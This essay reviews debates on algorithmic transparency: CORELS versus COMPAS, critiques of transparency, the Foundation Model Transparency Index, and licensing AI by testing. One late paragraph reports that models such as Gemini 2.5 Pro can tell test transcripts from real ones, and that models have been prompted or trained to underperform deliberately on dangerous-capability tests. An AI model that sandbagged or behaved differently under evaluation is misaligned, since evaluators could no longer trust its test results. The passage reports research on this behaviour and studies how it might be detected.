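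There are too many possible lists to check one by one. CORELS builds lists rule by rule and calculates the lowest score that each unfinished list could still achieve. Suppose the best complete list so far scores 0.36, and the first three rules of another already misclassify 34 percent of the people in the data. However that list continues, it cannot score below 0.34 + 0.03 = 0.37, so the algorithm discards it along with every longer list that begins the same way. Once CORELS has checked or discarded every possible list, it has proved that no list scores better than the best one it found. Rudin reported that this took less than a minute for the Broward County data. The proof covers only the training data, the chosen λ and the conditions from which the algorithm was allowed to build rules.

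### How many forms contain a mistake?

Rudin used the length of the COMPAS questionnaire to show how easily a complicated system can go wrong. If staff make a mistake on 1 percent of items and the mistakes are independent, the chance that a form with 130 items contains at least one is

1 − 0.99^130 ≈ 0.73.

So about 73 percent of forms would contain a mistake. But a mistake matters only if the score uses that item. equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, a reply to a different article about COMPAS, states that the risk assessment has only six inputs and that most of the 137 items measure people's needs, such as treatment or training. In their 2020 reply, Rudin and colleagues accepted that the score for violent reoffending uses at most 26 of the items. The two counts may be compatible, because COMPAS combines groups of answers into subscales and the company may be counting each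 subscale as one input. The share of forms with a relevant mistake would be about 23 percent with 26 items, 6 percent with six, and 3 percent with the three facts in the CORELS list.

The corrected figures still favour short models, though by less than Rudin's original figure did. But a short model does not remove the danger. Rudin and colleagues describe a Californian case in which someone mistyped a defendant's criminal history into a very simple scoring system. A court released him, and he murdered a bystander before his trial.

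A simple public formula makes it easier to show that a mistake mattered. Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner, noticed an error on his COMPAS form only after a board had refused him parole. Because the formula was secret, he could not show that the error had changed his score, and so he could not get the decision changed. With the three-rule list, he could have corrected the entry and worked out the new result himself.

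### The dispute over race

COMPAS is best known from a 2016 investigation by ProPublica. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared defendants' scores in Broward County with their arrests over the next two years. Among people with no new arrest, 45 percent of black defendants and 23 percent of white defendants had medium or high scores. Among those with a new arrest, 28 percent of black defendants and 48 percent of white defendants had low scores.

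equivant's *Response to ProPublica* rejected the conclusion that the scores were racially biased. The company preferred to ask how often people with a given score went on to be arrested, and on that measure the groups look similar. Of those with a medium or high score, 63 percent of black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants had a new arrest. Both sets of figures can be correct because the groups had different arrest rates overall, 51 and 39 percent in ProPublica's data. When arrest rates differ like this, a score that is about equally reliable for both groups will usually produce more false alarms in the group with more arrests.

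Rudin criticizes another part of ProPublica's work, a statistical model the reporters fitted to the scores to see whether race still made a difference among people of similar age, sex, criminal record and later arrests. They found that black defendants were 45 percent more likely to get a medium or high score. She regards this model as a typical post-hoc explanation, a simple imitation of a secret formula that people mistook for the formula itself.

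Rudin and colleagues tried to reconstruct the real COMPAS formula. According to Northpointe's guide for practitioners, the score falls by the same amount with each year of age. If so, the lowest scores at each age, which should belong to people with no prior criminal record, would lie along a straight line. Instead, they fell steeply until about age 33 and more slowly after that. Rudin and colleagues subtracted this age effect and tried to predict the rest of the score. Their predictions were almost as good without race as with it, so they suggested that COMPAS depends on race weakly, if at all, after accounting for age and criminal record.

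Rudin, Wang and Coker originally wrote that ProPublica had gone wrong by assuming a straight-line effect of age. But ProPublica's published results show that the reporters had sorted people into three age bands (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45). In the journal version, *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (2020), they say only that ProPublica "assumed a specific form for age". A weaker criticism is still possible. The middle band treats people of 26 and 44 alike, and black defendants in the data were younger, with a median age of 27 against 33 for white defendants. Some of what looks like an effect of race could therefore be an effect of age.

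ProPublica defended its conclusion in its *Technical Response to Northpointe*, pointing out that the racial gap remained after the reporters adjusted for age, record, sex and later arrests. The gap grew when they counted only high scores as predictions of an arrest, with black defendants three times as likely as white defendants to be wrongly flagged. In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) applied methods designed to separate causes from correlations. They conclude that race causes higher scores and that models like COMPAS add to the bias already in the data. They also stress that the data record arrests, not crimes, so a higher arrest rate among black defendants does not show that they commit more crime.

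None of this settles what is in the formula. The public data leave out the answers to the questions about work, education and drug use, some of which may be closely related to race. This is a problem for ProPublica's analysis, for later work on the same data, and for Rudin and colleagues, who admit that they cannot verify their reconstruction and could not explain much of the score from criminal records.

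The unequal false alarms do not depend on any reconstruction. Rudin and colleagues reply that a rule based only on age would produce them too. If a court predicted an arrest for everyone aged 24 or under, the false-alarm rate would be about 10 percentage points higher for black defendants than for white defendants. The gap for COMPAS is 22 points, and Rudin's team thinks criminal records might account for the rest. Age does seem to matter a lot in COMPAS. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) found that the scores identify people under 25 almost as well as they identify people who will be arrested again.

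Rudin blames the whole dispute on secrecy, since nobody would have had to guess at a published formula. Publication would certainly show whether the questions about work raise a person's score. People would still have to decide whether courts should hold youth against a defendant when this affects black defendants more often, though Rudin and colleagues reasonably think that seeing the formula would make this easier to debate. In her reply to them, *Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment*, the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova pointed out that researchers had exposed unfair systems in healthcare and face analysis with simple comparisons of results, without an interpretable model. ProPublica's reporters likewise calculated false-alarm rates without knowing the formula.

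### Why a simple model often exists

Three rules can match a professional risk assessment, and Rudin thinks we should often expect such results because of the Rashomon set, the set of models that fit the data about equally well. If these models are numerous and varied, they probably include one simple enough to understand.

In 2018 she offered this as a theory. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, restated it with the support of later mathematical work. Breiman was the statistician who named the Rashomon effect in 2001, but he also believed that accurate models generally have to be complex. Rudin argues that the effect undermines that belief:

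1. Many outcomes are noisy, meaning that the recorded facts do not determine them. Two people with the same age and record may behave differently after release.
2. Noise makes complex models less reliable, because they fit accidents in the training data and then do worse on new cases.
3. Developers respond by limiting themselves to simpler models. Among these, a larger share perform about equally well.
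4. Simple models can often approximate complex ones closely. When there are many good complex models, some of them will have a simple approximation that is nearly as accurate.
5. So the set of good models is likely to include a simple one.

Suppose 100 defendants have identical records and 40 of them will be arrested again. No model can distinguish between them, so the most accurate prediction is "no arrest" for everyone, which is right 60 times. A more complex model cannot do better without new information. Or suppose that risk falls with age along an irregular curve, and that a model approximating the curve with three straight lines loses only half a percentage point of accuracy. If the set allows a loss of one point, this simpler model belongs to it.

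The argument makes a simple model likely but does not guarantee one. The fourth step fails if no simple type of model comes close to the good complex ones. Rudin's simple models include plain weighted sums, carefully optimised decision trees, and models that add up a separate curve for each input. She thinks Breiman saw a trade-off partly because the computers of his time could not find the best small trees. Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at the company Fair Isaac, told Breiman in 2001 that one of its scorecards had slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman dismissed this as an exception.

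Rudin limits the argument to noisy problems, where the facts don't fully determine the answer. She excludes image recognition, because a photograph of a chair always contains a chair, and puts language in the same category. She acknowledges that enormously complex neural networks dominate both fields. In 2018 she had some hope for interpretable models of images, and described a network that identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph, such as the head or throat, with typical examples from its training data. It was about as accurate as the ordinary networks her colleagues had derived it from. But the Rashomon argument applies to scores for bail, credit or welfare fraud, and gives no reason to expect an interpretable substitute for a large language model.

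When there are many good models, somebody also has to choose between them. *Learning Fair Rule Lists* (2019) contains several short rule lists for the COMPAS data, each built to satisfy a different definition of fairness. Two of them are right 64.2 and 64.5 percent of the time, and others only 58 to 60 percent. Rudin welcomes the choice because experts can pick whichever accurate model they find easiest to understand. It is less reassuring for a defendant, because two equally accurate lists may give different predictions about him, just as two fraud scores might differ for the welfare claimant.

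### Profit, secrecy and a proposed mandate

Rudin gives a mainly commercial explanation for why courts would pay for complicated models even if simple ones do as well. A company can charge for a secret score, but nobody would pay for three rules that fit on an index card. She describes a "conflict of responsibility", in which companies profit from a model without necessarily being responsible for the quality of individual predictions. If a mistake in a prisoner's score keeps him in jail for extra years, the company that designed the score loses nothing, so it has little incentive to make the score easy to use and check. Rudin compares this to the credit rating agencies that misjudged mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis.

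Vendors can reply that secrecy rewards investment and stops people from gaming the system. Rudin accepts that companies need some reward, and suggests paying developers a lump sum for a model that then becomes public. She is less sympathetic to the worry about gaming, because she thinks a credit score that people can raise without becoming more creditworthy was probably badly designed. This argument is persuasive for credit but less so for fraud detection, where people may learn from a published rule what to hide.

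She makes two policy proposals:

- For certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. Selling one anyway could count as a form of false advertising.
- As a weaker alternative, any organisation that introduces a black box should have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

The stronger rule would put the burden on vendors, but it depends on somebody finding the interpretable model, and vendors would have little reason to look hard. The weaker rule would at least force them to try, though they could try badly. Rudin complains that researchers exaggerate the success of new methods by putting less effort into the older ones they compare them with, and a vendor would have a stronger motive to do the same. Either rule would probably need an independent body to run the comparison. That body would also have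 to decide what equal performance means, since COMPAS gives ten levels of risk and the CORELS list gives only a yes or no. Rudin recognises that applying the stronger rule too widely could drive companies away from areas where machine learning would help.

COMPAS is an awkward example for an argument about modelling methods because, by Rudin's own account, its documentation suggests that it would be an interpretable model if Northpointe published it. The company told Rudin and her colleagues that the scores come from logistic regression, a standard statistical method, with a small number of inputs. It also said that every agency using COMPAS already has full access to its variables and logic. Rudin and her colleagues replied that the people the agencies score do not have this access. In Wisconsin, the reports that judges use at sentencing must warn them that the company has cited trade secrecy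 to avoid disclosing how it weighs the factors.

COMPAS is therefore opaque because it is secret, not because it is complex, and a better modelling method would not make it transparent. CORELS can show that a court could manage without COMPAS, but only the company, or someone with power over it, can publish the formula. A vendor could also keep a three-rule list secret, and a defendant would then know no more about his score than Rodríguez did. Rudin's stronger rule would cover that case, because she counts secret models as black boxes however simple they are, but it would rely on legal compulsion.

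## Ananny and Crawford's critique of transparency

Rudin wants the people affected by a formula to be able to read it. Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford doubt that this would be enough to hold anyone to account. In *Seeing without knowing* (2016), an article in *New Media & Society*, they ask whether anyone can open a black box and whether opening it would be sufficient.

Their target is a chain of reasoning behind many calls for transparency:

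1. People who can observe a system gain insight into it.
2. Enough insight gives them knowledge of how it works.
3. With this knowledge, they can control the system and hold its makers and users to account.

Any of these steps can fail. The welfare claimant might receive the fraud formula and not understand it, or understand it and still be unable to get it changed.

Ananny and Crawford trace the ideal of transparency partly to Enlightenment scientists, who hoped to escape individual points of view by accumulating facts. Campaigners for open government had a similar hope for politics. In 1913 the American lawyer Louis Brandeis compared publicity to disinfecting sunlight. The US Congress passed the Freedom of Information Act in 1966 to end what the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem* describes as an increasingly shadowy administrative state.

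Ananny and Crawford list ten limitations of the ideal of transparency. Some concern people's power to act on information, some concern the audience that receives it, and others concern the system people are trying to see.

### Information without power

Disclosure may have no effect if nobody can punish the organisation, because it can then ignore the shame that was supposed to make it change. If the welfare agency publishes figures showing that its fraud score is often wrong, and no tribunal or minister acts on them, claimants will know more about the problem but still lose their benefits. *Transparency ≠ Accountability*, an essay from the American research institute Data & Society, is harsher, arguing that algorithmic transparency "creates false hope" and distracts people from the politics involved.

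Disclosure can also do harm. If the agency published the old case files used to build the score, outsiders could check them for bias but could also read about the people in them. Removing names may not be enough to protect them, since *Applying Transparency in Artificial Intelligence based Personalization Systems* (2020) warns that full disclosure can allow others to re-identify people, especially in finance and medicine. Disclosure may also hurt companies and sometimes their customers. *Rideshare Transparency* (2024), which favours more disclosure by ride-hailing platforms, acknowledges that disclosure could make their pricing models converge and so reduce competition.

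The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues in *Transparency is Surveillance* that transparency can make decisions worse. He starts from Onora O'Neill's argument that people who must justify themselves in public hide their real reasons and invent more acceptable ones. Nguyen thinks it can be worse when experts comply honestly, because they then act only on reasons the public can follow and lose much of the benefit of their expertise. An experienced caseworker may recognise that a claimant's muddled papers come from confusion rather than fraud, but if she has to defend every decision to the public, she may find it safer to follow the score.

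These harms do not justify keeping everything secret, and Ananny and Crawford call the choice between complete secrecy and total openness a false one. The agency could publish its error rates, show each claimant her own record, and let an auditor read the case files in confidence. Lawyers call this last arrangement "qualified transparency", and *High-risk AI transparency?* examines the version that the European Union's AI Act provides for oversight bodies. Qualified transparency also creates a problem that *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020) calls recursive oversight. An auditor with full access could misuse the information, so someone has to oversee the auditor.

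### What the audience can do with a disclosure

When an organisation publishes information, individuals have to find it, interpret it and decide whether it matters. Ananny and Crawford link this to a market view in which well-informed people protect themselves by choosing carefully. But the claimant cannot switch to another benefits agency, and she would have to study the vendor's documents while trying to replace the money she needs for rent. *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (2023) notes that the burden is heavier for people without technical training, and that disclosure can give them a false sense of power.

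Seeing how a system is built is also different from understanding how it behaves. People often learn about complicated things by using them and watching what happens. The claimant might learn more from a web page where she could change the number of house moves and see the new score than from a printout of the code. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025) uses a distinction by David Heald, a scholar of public administration, between "nominal" transparency, where the audience cannot use the information, and "effective" transparency, where it can.

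Professionals may prefer nominal transparency because they have an interest in keeping their expertise exclusive. They may be open only with one another, or on terms that keep outsiders dependent on them. The vendor's statisticians could publish a technical report on the score and then insist that only statisticians are competent to criticise it. A claimants' association would have the report but would still need a statistician to explain it.

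Governments and companies often promote transparency as a way to build trust, but Ananny and Crawford deny that it reliably does so. According to *SoK* (2023), a survey of technologies that keep public logs, freedom of information has not increased trust in government. Transparency can succeed without increasing trust, because people who learn that a score is unreliable ought to trust it less. In *Transparency is not binary* (2021), the computer scientist Joanna Bryson complains that some governments ask her how to make people trust AI when they really want to exercise power with fewer restraints.

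### Systems that are hard to see

An organisation can hide a fact by releasing too much information. It may do so accidentally, as when an agency puts thousands of files online and nobody notices the one memo about how it chose a threshold, or deliberately, as in Pasquale's example of a reply of 30 million pages. Smaller disclosures can hide facts too, because someone has to choose what goes into them. Flyverbom (2016) therefore treats transparency as a way of managing what other people see.

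Some systems remain opaque even after full disclosure because of what Burrell called complexity. The model could have learned from the old case files to treat migrants worse, even if the vendor's code never mentions them. A reviewer who read only the code would find nothing wrong.

Systems also change. Suppose the agency stops the claimant's benefit in November, the vendor retrains the model in January, and the tribunal hears her appeal in March. The vendor can no longer show the tribunal the model that flagged her. The agency could prevent this by storing every version, but someone would have to make it do so before the dispute began. The timing of disclosure also matters. If people learn about the error rate a year after the agency buys the score, councillors can no longer stop the purchase and claimants can only complain.

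### Looking across the system

Ananny and Crawford propose looking across a system instead of inside one part of it. They draw on actor-network theory, a sociological approach that explains events through the relations among people, institutions and objects. On this view, a fraud score stops someone's benefit only in combination with a contract, a threshold, a manager's instructions and a caseworker who has little time to question the score.

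This approach can reveal mistakes that no inspection of the model would find. To discover that the welfare agency was stopping payments because of a score meant only to select files for review, someone would have to compare the vendor's design documents with the agency's instructions to its staff.

Ananny and Crawford also turn each limitation into a question for anyone who wants to hold a system accountable. For the welfare agency, the questions might be:

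| Limitation | Question |
|---|---|
| No link to power | Who can make the agency change the score if it is faulty? |
| Harm | Whom would disclosure expose, and who will protect them? |
| False choice between secrecy and openness | What should the public, the auditor and the claimant each see? |
| Burden on individuals | Who will study the information on claimants' behalf? |
| Seeing without understanding | Can claimants try different inputs and watch the score change? |
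| Professional boundaries | Who decides whose criticism counts? |
| No assured trust | Whose trust does the agency want, and does it deserve it? |
| Buried information | Who chooses what the agency releases? |
| Technical limits | Does anyone understand the model well enough for the agency to use it? |
| Change over time | Which version produced this decision? |

The question about technical limits has the most radical implications. If even people with full access to a system cannot explain its failures, Ananny and Crawford want us to ask whether anyone should deploy it, or build it at all. Rudin reaches a similar position by a different argument, though she expects an interpretable model will usually be available instead.

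People can sometimes gain power over a system without seeing how it works inside. Murray-Rust and colleagues describe Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, which gave workers no way to tell one another about bad employers. A separate tool called Turkopticon let them share this information and then act together to get better jobs, although nobody had published Amazon's code.

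### No accountability without a critical audience

Unlike Turkopticon's reviews, many public models have no readers with a strong reason to examine them. *Transparent to whom?* (Kemper and Kolkman, 2019) argues that no amount of disclosure can make an algorithm accountable without a critical audience. The paper draws on Kolkman's fieldwork on eight cases of model use in government and the analytics industry.

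One of their examples is the 2050 Calculator, a British government model of energy use and emissions. Its developers published the whole model for anyone to examine, but noticed that very few people looked at the documentation. They also felt that people had become less inclined to challenge the results. Knowing that someone could check the model seems to have reassured people who never checked it themselves. This suggests that openness can protect a model from criticism, although the evidence is only the developers' impression, and nobody compared the Calculator with a similar model that had stayed secret.

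Good critics of a model are hard to find. The US Congressional Budget Office reviewed Pensim2, a British pensions model, and was well qualified to do so because the office used the same type of simulation. Kemper and Kolkman point out that this also made it unlikely to ask whether that type of simulation was the right choice. Even the people who worked on Pensim2 every day did not understand all of it. One developer had "no idea" how his colleagues had arrived at some of its parameters. Outsiders would have more trouble, especially since studying a model takes far longer than running it and its owners may replace it in the meantime.

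The COMPAS dispute supports Kemper and Kolkman's emphasis on a critical audience. The formula was secret, yet reporters and academics scrutinized it for years because they cared about the result. Even this determined audience needed some disclosure, since ProPublica had obtained the scores of thousands of defendants through a public records request. A critical audience also falls short of Bovens's forum, because reporters can question and judge a company but cannot order it to do anything.

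### How far does the critique go?

Few prominent advocates of algorithmic transparency accepted every step of the reasoning that Ananny and Crawford attack. Pasquale and Diakopoulos, for example, wanted regulation as well as disclosure. The critique applies more to organisations that publish a document and treat that as enough.

Ananny and Crawford concede that access to code may be necessary for accountability and deny only that it is sufficient. For most of the limitations they list, they describe what can go wrong but don't show how often it does. The remedies may also conflict. Someone who shortens 1,000 pages so that a claimant doesn't have to read them all can also leave out the embarrassing parts.

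A more serious weakness is that "looking across" does not establish who has to answer, to whom, or what happens if they refuse. In the nH Predict case, the court's order covered documents from across UnitedHealth's organisation, which is close to what Ananny and Crawford recommend. The court could insist because it had the power to compel evidence, whereas the company could have ignored a patients' group that asked for the same documents. Ananny and Crawford's questions would help a court or other forum to investigate, but somebody else has to create that forum.

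Some lawyers have defended disclosure more directly. In *Reclaiming transparency*, Busuioc, Curtin and Almada (2022) criticised the EU's AI Act, then still a draft, for allowing opaque practices and reinforcing secrecy requirements that "gag accountability in practice". They concluded that disclosure is necessary, even if not sufficient. This is compatible with Ananny and Crawford's position, but the emphasis matters when legislators are writing a law, because a vendor that wants to keep its model secret could cite all ten limitations to support its case. *Reclaiming transparency* calls for both stronger accountability and limits on secrecy. A tribunal needs both, since it cannot judge evidence that the law allows a vendor to withhold.

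The Knight First Amendment Institute essay suggests that government agencies could create a duty by making contracts conditional on sharing data. The welfare agency could refuse to buy the score unless the vendor agreed. The vendor would then have a clear obligation and could lose business if it refused. This would work only if the agency wanted the information, and an agency pleased with its savings might prefer not to ask.

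### How much do AI companies disclose?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much companies reveal about foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. Researchers from Stanford, Princeton and other American universities have published it since 2023. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), covers 13 companies.

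A company can earn one point for each of 100 indicators. Of these, 34 concern the data, computing power and other resources that went into its main model, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use and effects. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public sources with the help of an AI agent. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed 89 percent of the time. The companies could then correct or add to the record, and their changes raised the average score by almost 10 points.

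The final average was 41 out of 100, compared with 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, so transparency appears to have risen and then fallen sharply. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

The fall is hard to interpret because Wan and colleagues changed the test. They introduced 55 new indicators, made others stricter and left only nine unchanged. They also added companies, and two that had written their own reports in 2024, Anthropic and Mistral, did not do so in 2025. Companies score about half as much on average when the researchers write their reports, partly because a company writing its own can include facts it has never published. Even so, seven of the nine companies in both editions scored lower, with Meta falling from 60 to 31 and OpenAI from 49 to 35. Some companies clearly stopped disclosing information. In 2024 OpenAI named the company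 that supplied its computing power and AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data, but neither did so in 2025.

The pattern of disclosure fits the idea of managed visibility. On average, companies earned 69 percent of the points for their rules on acceptable use, but only 15 percent for the properties of their training data. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models can do, but only four published a risk evaluation carried out before release. None disclosed how far the test questions overlapped with the training data, so readers cannot tell how much of a good result comes from memorization.

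Open models are an almost literal case of seeing without knowing, because a researcher can download every number in a model and still not know what its developers trained it on. DeepSeek and Alibaba let anyone download their main models, but scored only 32 and 26. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full description of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

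IBM earned every point on the index for disclosing how it built its model, including the cost of about $10 million. Much of what its rivals keep secret is therefore easy enough to disclose. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* attributes the differences mainly to how much each company prioritises transparency. But companies also have different incentives. IBM sells mainly to businesses, which may demand assurances about what they are buying, while several other developers face copyright lawsuits that give them a reason to say little about their data.

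The researchers behind the index have been a critical audience with some influence. In 2024, companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. But the researchers cannot compel companies to take part. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74 percent in 2024 to 30 percent in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), and one company explained that its team was too busy. Anthropic said that the information was proprietary for each of 27 indicators. A regulator could have asked why the information for each indicator was proprietary.

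The first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), acknowledged that transparency does not amount to responsibility and that companies can use it to create an illusion of progress. The 2025 edition added three accountability indicators, which cover whistleblower protections, commitments to governments, and whether the company has a body that reviews its model before release. That body can be internal, so a company could earn all three points without giving any outsider the power to stop a release.

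## The case for testing and licensing systems without explaining them

A regulator that can stop a system's release might not need to understand how the system works. Medicine already works this way to some extent, and in 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that medical AI should too. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century though nobody is sure why it works. In both cases they relied on evidence that patients got better.

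London also argued that a plausible explanation can be worse than none. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because, in theory, removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials showed that the theory was false. London feared that doctors would make the same mistake with AI, choosing a readable model because its reasoning sounds right even when an opaque one would miss fewer diseases.

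London wanted regulators to limit each AI system to the tasks on which it had been shown to work, just as they license a medicine for particular conditions. A good accuracy figure alone would not be enough for hospitals to adopt a system. Developers would test it on data from varied settings, compare it with current care in trials that follow patients forward in time, and keep checking it after release. Such a trial partly answers Buijsman's objection that people can decide badly with an accurate system, because it measures what happens to patients when doctors use the system.

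A test on old records can miss a great deal. In one well-known case, a neural network predicted which pneumonia patients would die and ranked those with asthma as being at lower risk than average. The ranking matched the records because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which kept many of them alive. But a hospital that used the ranking to decide who needed intensive care would have denied it to patients who depended on it. London replied that the network correctly predicted deaths under normal care and that nobody should use it to answer a different question. That is right, but somebody first has to notice that deciding who needs intensive care is a different question. More records from the same hospitals would not have helped, since the asthmatic patients in them survived too. The researchers chose a less accurate model in which they could see and change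 the weight given to asthma.

Critics also doubt the comparison with medicines. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025) cites the reply that a drug's effects in a trial often carry over to ordinary practice, whereas a model may fail at another hospital in the same city. London could accept this argument, since it supports testing each system where doctors will use it. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (2025) points out that only specialists may operate radiography machines, because they need to know something about how the machine works to control the ways it can fail. But radiographers learn how the machine works in general, and AI users could have similar training without an explanation of every output.

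### What moved a decision and what justifies it

London's argument suits diagnosis, where the answer is right or wrong. Accuracy is harder to define when a hospital decides who gets a scarce kidney. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) argue that people affected by such decisions need a justification rather than an explanation.

The argument relies on a distinction from the philosophy of action. A motivating reason is what moved someone to act, and a normative reason is a consideration that really counts in favour of the action. In one example, John thinks he may have caught a blood-borne disease. He gives blood because he knows the service will test it and this is less trouble than seeing his doctor. His wish to be tested explains why he gives blood, but it doesn't justify putting patients at risk.

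In a 2026 article, Babic and colleagues argue that methods like LIME and SHAP are presented as giving motivating reasons, the factors that actually produced an output, but supply only an approximation fitted afterwards to one case. Babic and Cohen had already called such methods "insincere-by-design" in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"* (2023). Babic and colleagues add that the methods supply at most normative reasons, which would justify the output. They later question even that, because a technical approximation does not reliably track what matters morally. A refused borrower who learns that debt lowered her score by 3 points still does not know whether debt should count that much.

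Their criticism is too broad if it covers every explanation produced afterwards, because a counterfactual can describe a model's behavior exactly. But even an accurate counterfactual does not justify the refusal, so their main point still holds.

Babic and colleagues use two medical cases to argue that explanation is neither necessary nor sufficient for using a model ethically. In the first, a model estimates when a patient will die. Researchers at Stanford built a similar model to help with palliative care, a neural network that uses health records to predict death within 3 to 12 months. Explaining the calculation would not settle whether a doctor should tell the patient, who may not want to know. In the second case, a model allocates donated organs. A list of the model's weights does not show whether the resulting pattern of who gets an organ is morally acceptable.

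In one thought experiment, an organ-allocation rule is simple, public and fair, except that it reduces a patient's chances by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. Everyone can understand the rule, but understanding it makes them trust it less, so transparency does not guarantee trust. Conversely, people trust paracetamol without knowing exactly how it works, largely because they trust the institutions that test and approve medicines.

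The red car example also shows what testing can miss. Suppose 5 of the 1,000 patients in a queue own such cars, and without the rule each would have a 40 percent chance of a kidney this year. The rule lowers that to 36 percent, so the expected number of transplants among the five falls from 2 to 1.8. No audit of one year's results could detect this difference, but anyone who read the rule would immediately see that it puts these patients at a disadvantage. People are right to distrust the rule, and they can do so only because it is transparent.

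Babic and colleagues suggest that a hospital could justify an organ allocation without explaining the model, by weighing each patient's need, chance of a successful transplant and expected years of healthy life, and by ruling out factors like race whatever the consequences. They imagine a queue of 100 people in which 50 older white patients in poor health hold the first 50 places, ahead of 50 younger black patients in good health. It is hard to see what could justify placing one of the black patients, Tom, at number 57, and nobody needs to inspect the model to see the problem. The queue might be defensible if a fair lottery had produced it, though Babic and colleagues think a lottery would normally be the wrong way to allocate organs. They leave open whether a justification should concern the process, the results or both.

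*"Just" accuracy?* (2022) argues, by contrast, that procedural fairness requires explainability when hospitals use AI to allocate medical resources. The lottery example gives this some support, because Tom cannot tell whether he lost a fair draw or the model marked him down for his race unless somebody can explain how the process worked.

Babic and colleagues compare their proposal to an American appeals court. The court asks whether the reasons in the trial judge's written opinion are sound, even if something else may have influenced her, such as sympathy for the police from her time as a prosecutor. But a judge's opinion applies its reasons to the case before her. A welfare agency could give good reasons for stopping payments to fraudsters that do not apply to the claimant, whom the model flagged because she had moved house. The agency would have to find evidence of fraud in her own file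 or find out what the model had relied on.

This objection may not be fatal, because Babic and colleagues want people, not software, to write the justifications. They think a written justification gives others something to challenge and makes an institution reflect, though they admit it can also become a way to placate people. The problem is smaller for interpretable models, which they support where developers can build them, because the agency can read the grounds for each score.

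### The open-box fallacy

In *The Open-Box Fallacy*, Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) propose a list of evidence to ask for when licensing an opaque system. They agree that evidence about a model's internal workings is useful, but argue that it is a fallacy to make it the decisive condition for using the model. A hospital lets a surgeon operate without a theory of how her mind works. It relies on exams, supervised practice, records of her results, liability, and a procedure for taking away her licence.

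Advocates of licensing by testing would license a model only for particular uses, because its abilities can vary sharply between similar tasks. They cite an experiment in which management consultants did better on many tasks with AI, but on one complex task were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution than those without it. Exam results probably predict a surgeon's skill at related tasks better than test results predict a model's.

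Their standard, Verification Coverage, has six components. The table applies them to the welfare risk score, supposing the agency has a named director in charge and sends investigators to check a sample of files, but has no plans for errors after launch.

| Component | What it requires | The welfare score |
|---|---|---|
| Domain coverage | Real use stays within the authorised purpose | Missing: the vendor designed the score to select files for review, and the agency stops payments with it |
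| Verifier strength | Somebody can check the outputs | Present, if the sample includes claimants whom the score did not flag |
| Monitoring maturity | A statistically valid plan detects failures and changes after release | Missing |
| Accountability clarity | A named party is responsible | Present: the director |
| Contestability | Affected people can get reasons and appeal | Missing: there is a tribunal, but the formula is secret |
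| Revocation readiness | Set triggers and a named person can end the use | Missing |

Each component scores 1 if it is present and properly documented, and 0 if not. The overall result is the lowest of the six scores:

VC = min(v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅, v₆).

The welfare score gets 0, so the agency may not use it. Suppose the agency then limits the score to selecting files, starts monitoring it and gives claimants reasons, but still has no procedure for withdrawing it. The average would be a respectable 5/6, or 83 percent, but the minimum would still be 0. Konrad and colleagues chose the minimum because strength in one component does not make up for a gap in another. A low error rate does not help a claimant who cannot appeal. Even a result of 1 only allows the responsible institution to consider approval.

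The rule is strict, but somebody must decide what counts as present, such as whether it is enough for 90 percent of the agency's uses to be within the authorised purpose. Konrad and colleagues also rated existing American and European arrangements for medicine, credit, employment, autonomous systems and criminal justice as high, medium or low on each component, and all five received at least one low rating. If a low rating counted as 0, none of these arrangements would be enough by itself to authorise a system, and each organisation would have to fill the gap.

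Contestability still requires explanation, because affected people must be able to obtain reasons. Konrad and colleagues would keep explanations but stop treating knowledge of a model's internals as the test for releasing it. They cite counterfactuals and the notices that American lenders must send to refused applicants as evidence that people can contest the decisions of opaque systems. The welfare agency could therefore keep a complex model, but it would have to give the claimant reasons for the decision.

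Testing language models is also difficult because a model may behave differently when it is being tested. Konrad and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to tell test transcripts from real ones. Given one of each, it would correctly identify the test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people. Other researchers have prompted or trained models to do badly on purpose in tests of dangerous abilities. Konrad and colleagues accept that looking inside a model is plausibly the most direct way to detect hidden aims, but they refuse to make it a universal requirement, partly because information inside a model does not always affect its output. Their own argument suggests, though, that internal evidence may sometimes be essential when a model can recognise a test.

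### Is there a double standard?

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, think people often demand more from machines than from one another. A loan officer may decide within seconds because an applicant is well dressed, and then sincerely give a different reason. People do not have access to most of the processes in their own brains. Zerilli and colleagues therefore object to rules requiring an AI system to reveal its inner workings when a human official need only give a few sentences about what mattered most.

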